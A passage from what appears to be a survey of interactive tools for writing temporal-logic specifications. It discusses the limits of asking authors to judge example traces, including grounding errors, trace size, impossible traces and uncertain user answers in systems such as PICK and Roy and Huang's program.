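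Judging traces can't reveal a grounding error either, because the author sees "red on" whichever variable r stands for. Someone has to check separately that r stands for the right variable.

Traces also become harder to judge as systems grow. PICK's participants had three lights to consider, and traces of two or three states could distinguish the larger candidates. One of the hardware modules in the SynthTL study has 29 variables, so a four-state trace would contain 116 true-or-false values. ARTEMIS showed an average of 3.3 variables per trace because each question covers one part at a time. But a question about one part may not reveal a mistake in how the parts fit together.

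Some computed traces could never happen, such as a robot being in two places at once, and it's unclear how an author should judge them. Roy and Huang avoid this by giving their program a model of the environment. In their taxi example, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" count as the same requirement, because nobody can be delivered without a pickup. The author answers fewer pointless questions, but the result depends on the model being accurate.

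Finally, judging a trace may require the author to decide something they have never considered. In one of Roy and Huang's examples, a robot picks up objects and delivers them, and the program asks about the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The simulated user has a formula that forbids a second pickup before a delivery, so it rejects the trace immediately. A person might not know whether the robot may carry two objects, and might answer differently the next day. PICK lets users choose "unsure" and change earlier answers. When a user rewrites the requirement, PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates, so an author who has changed their mind needs to correct those answers too.
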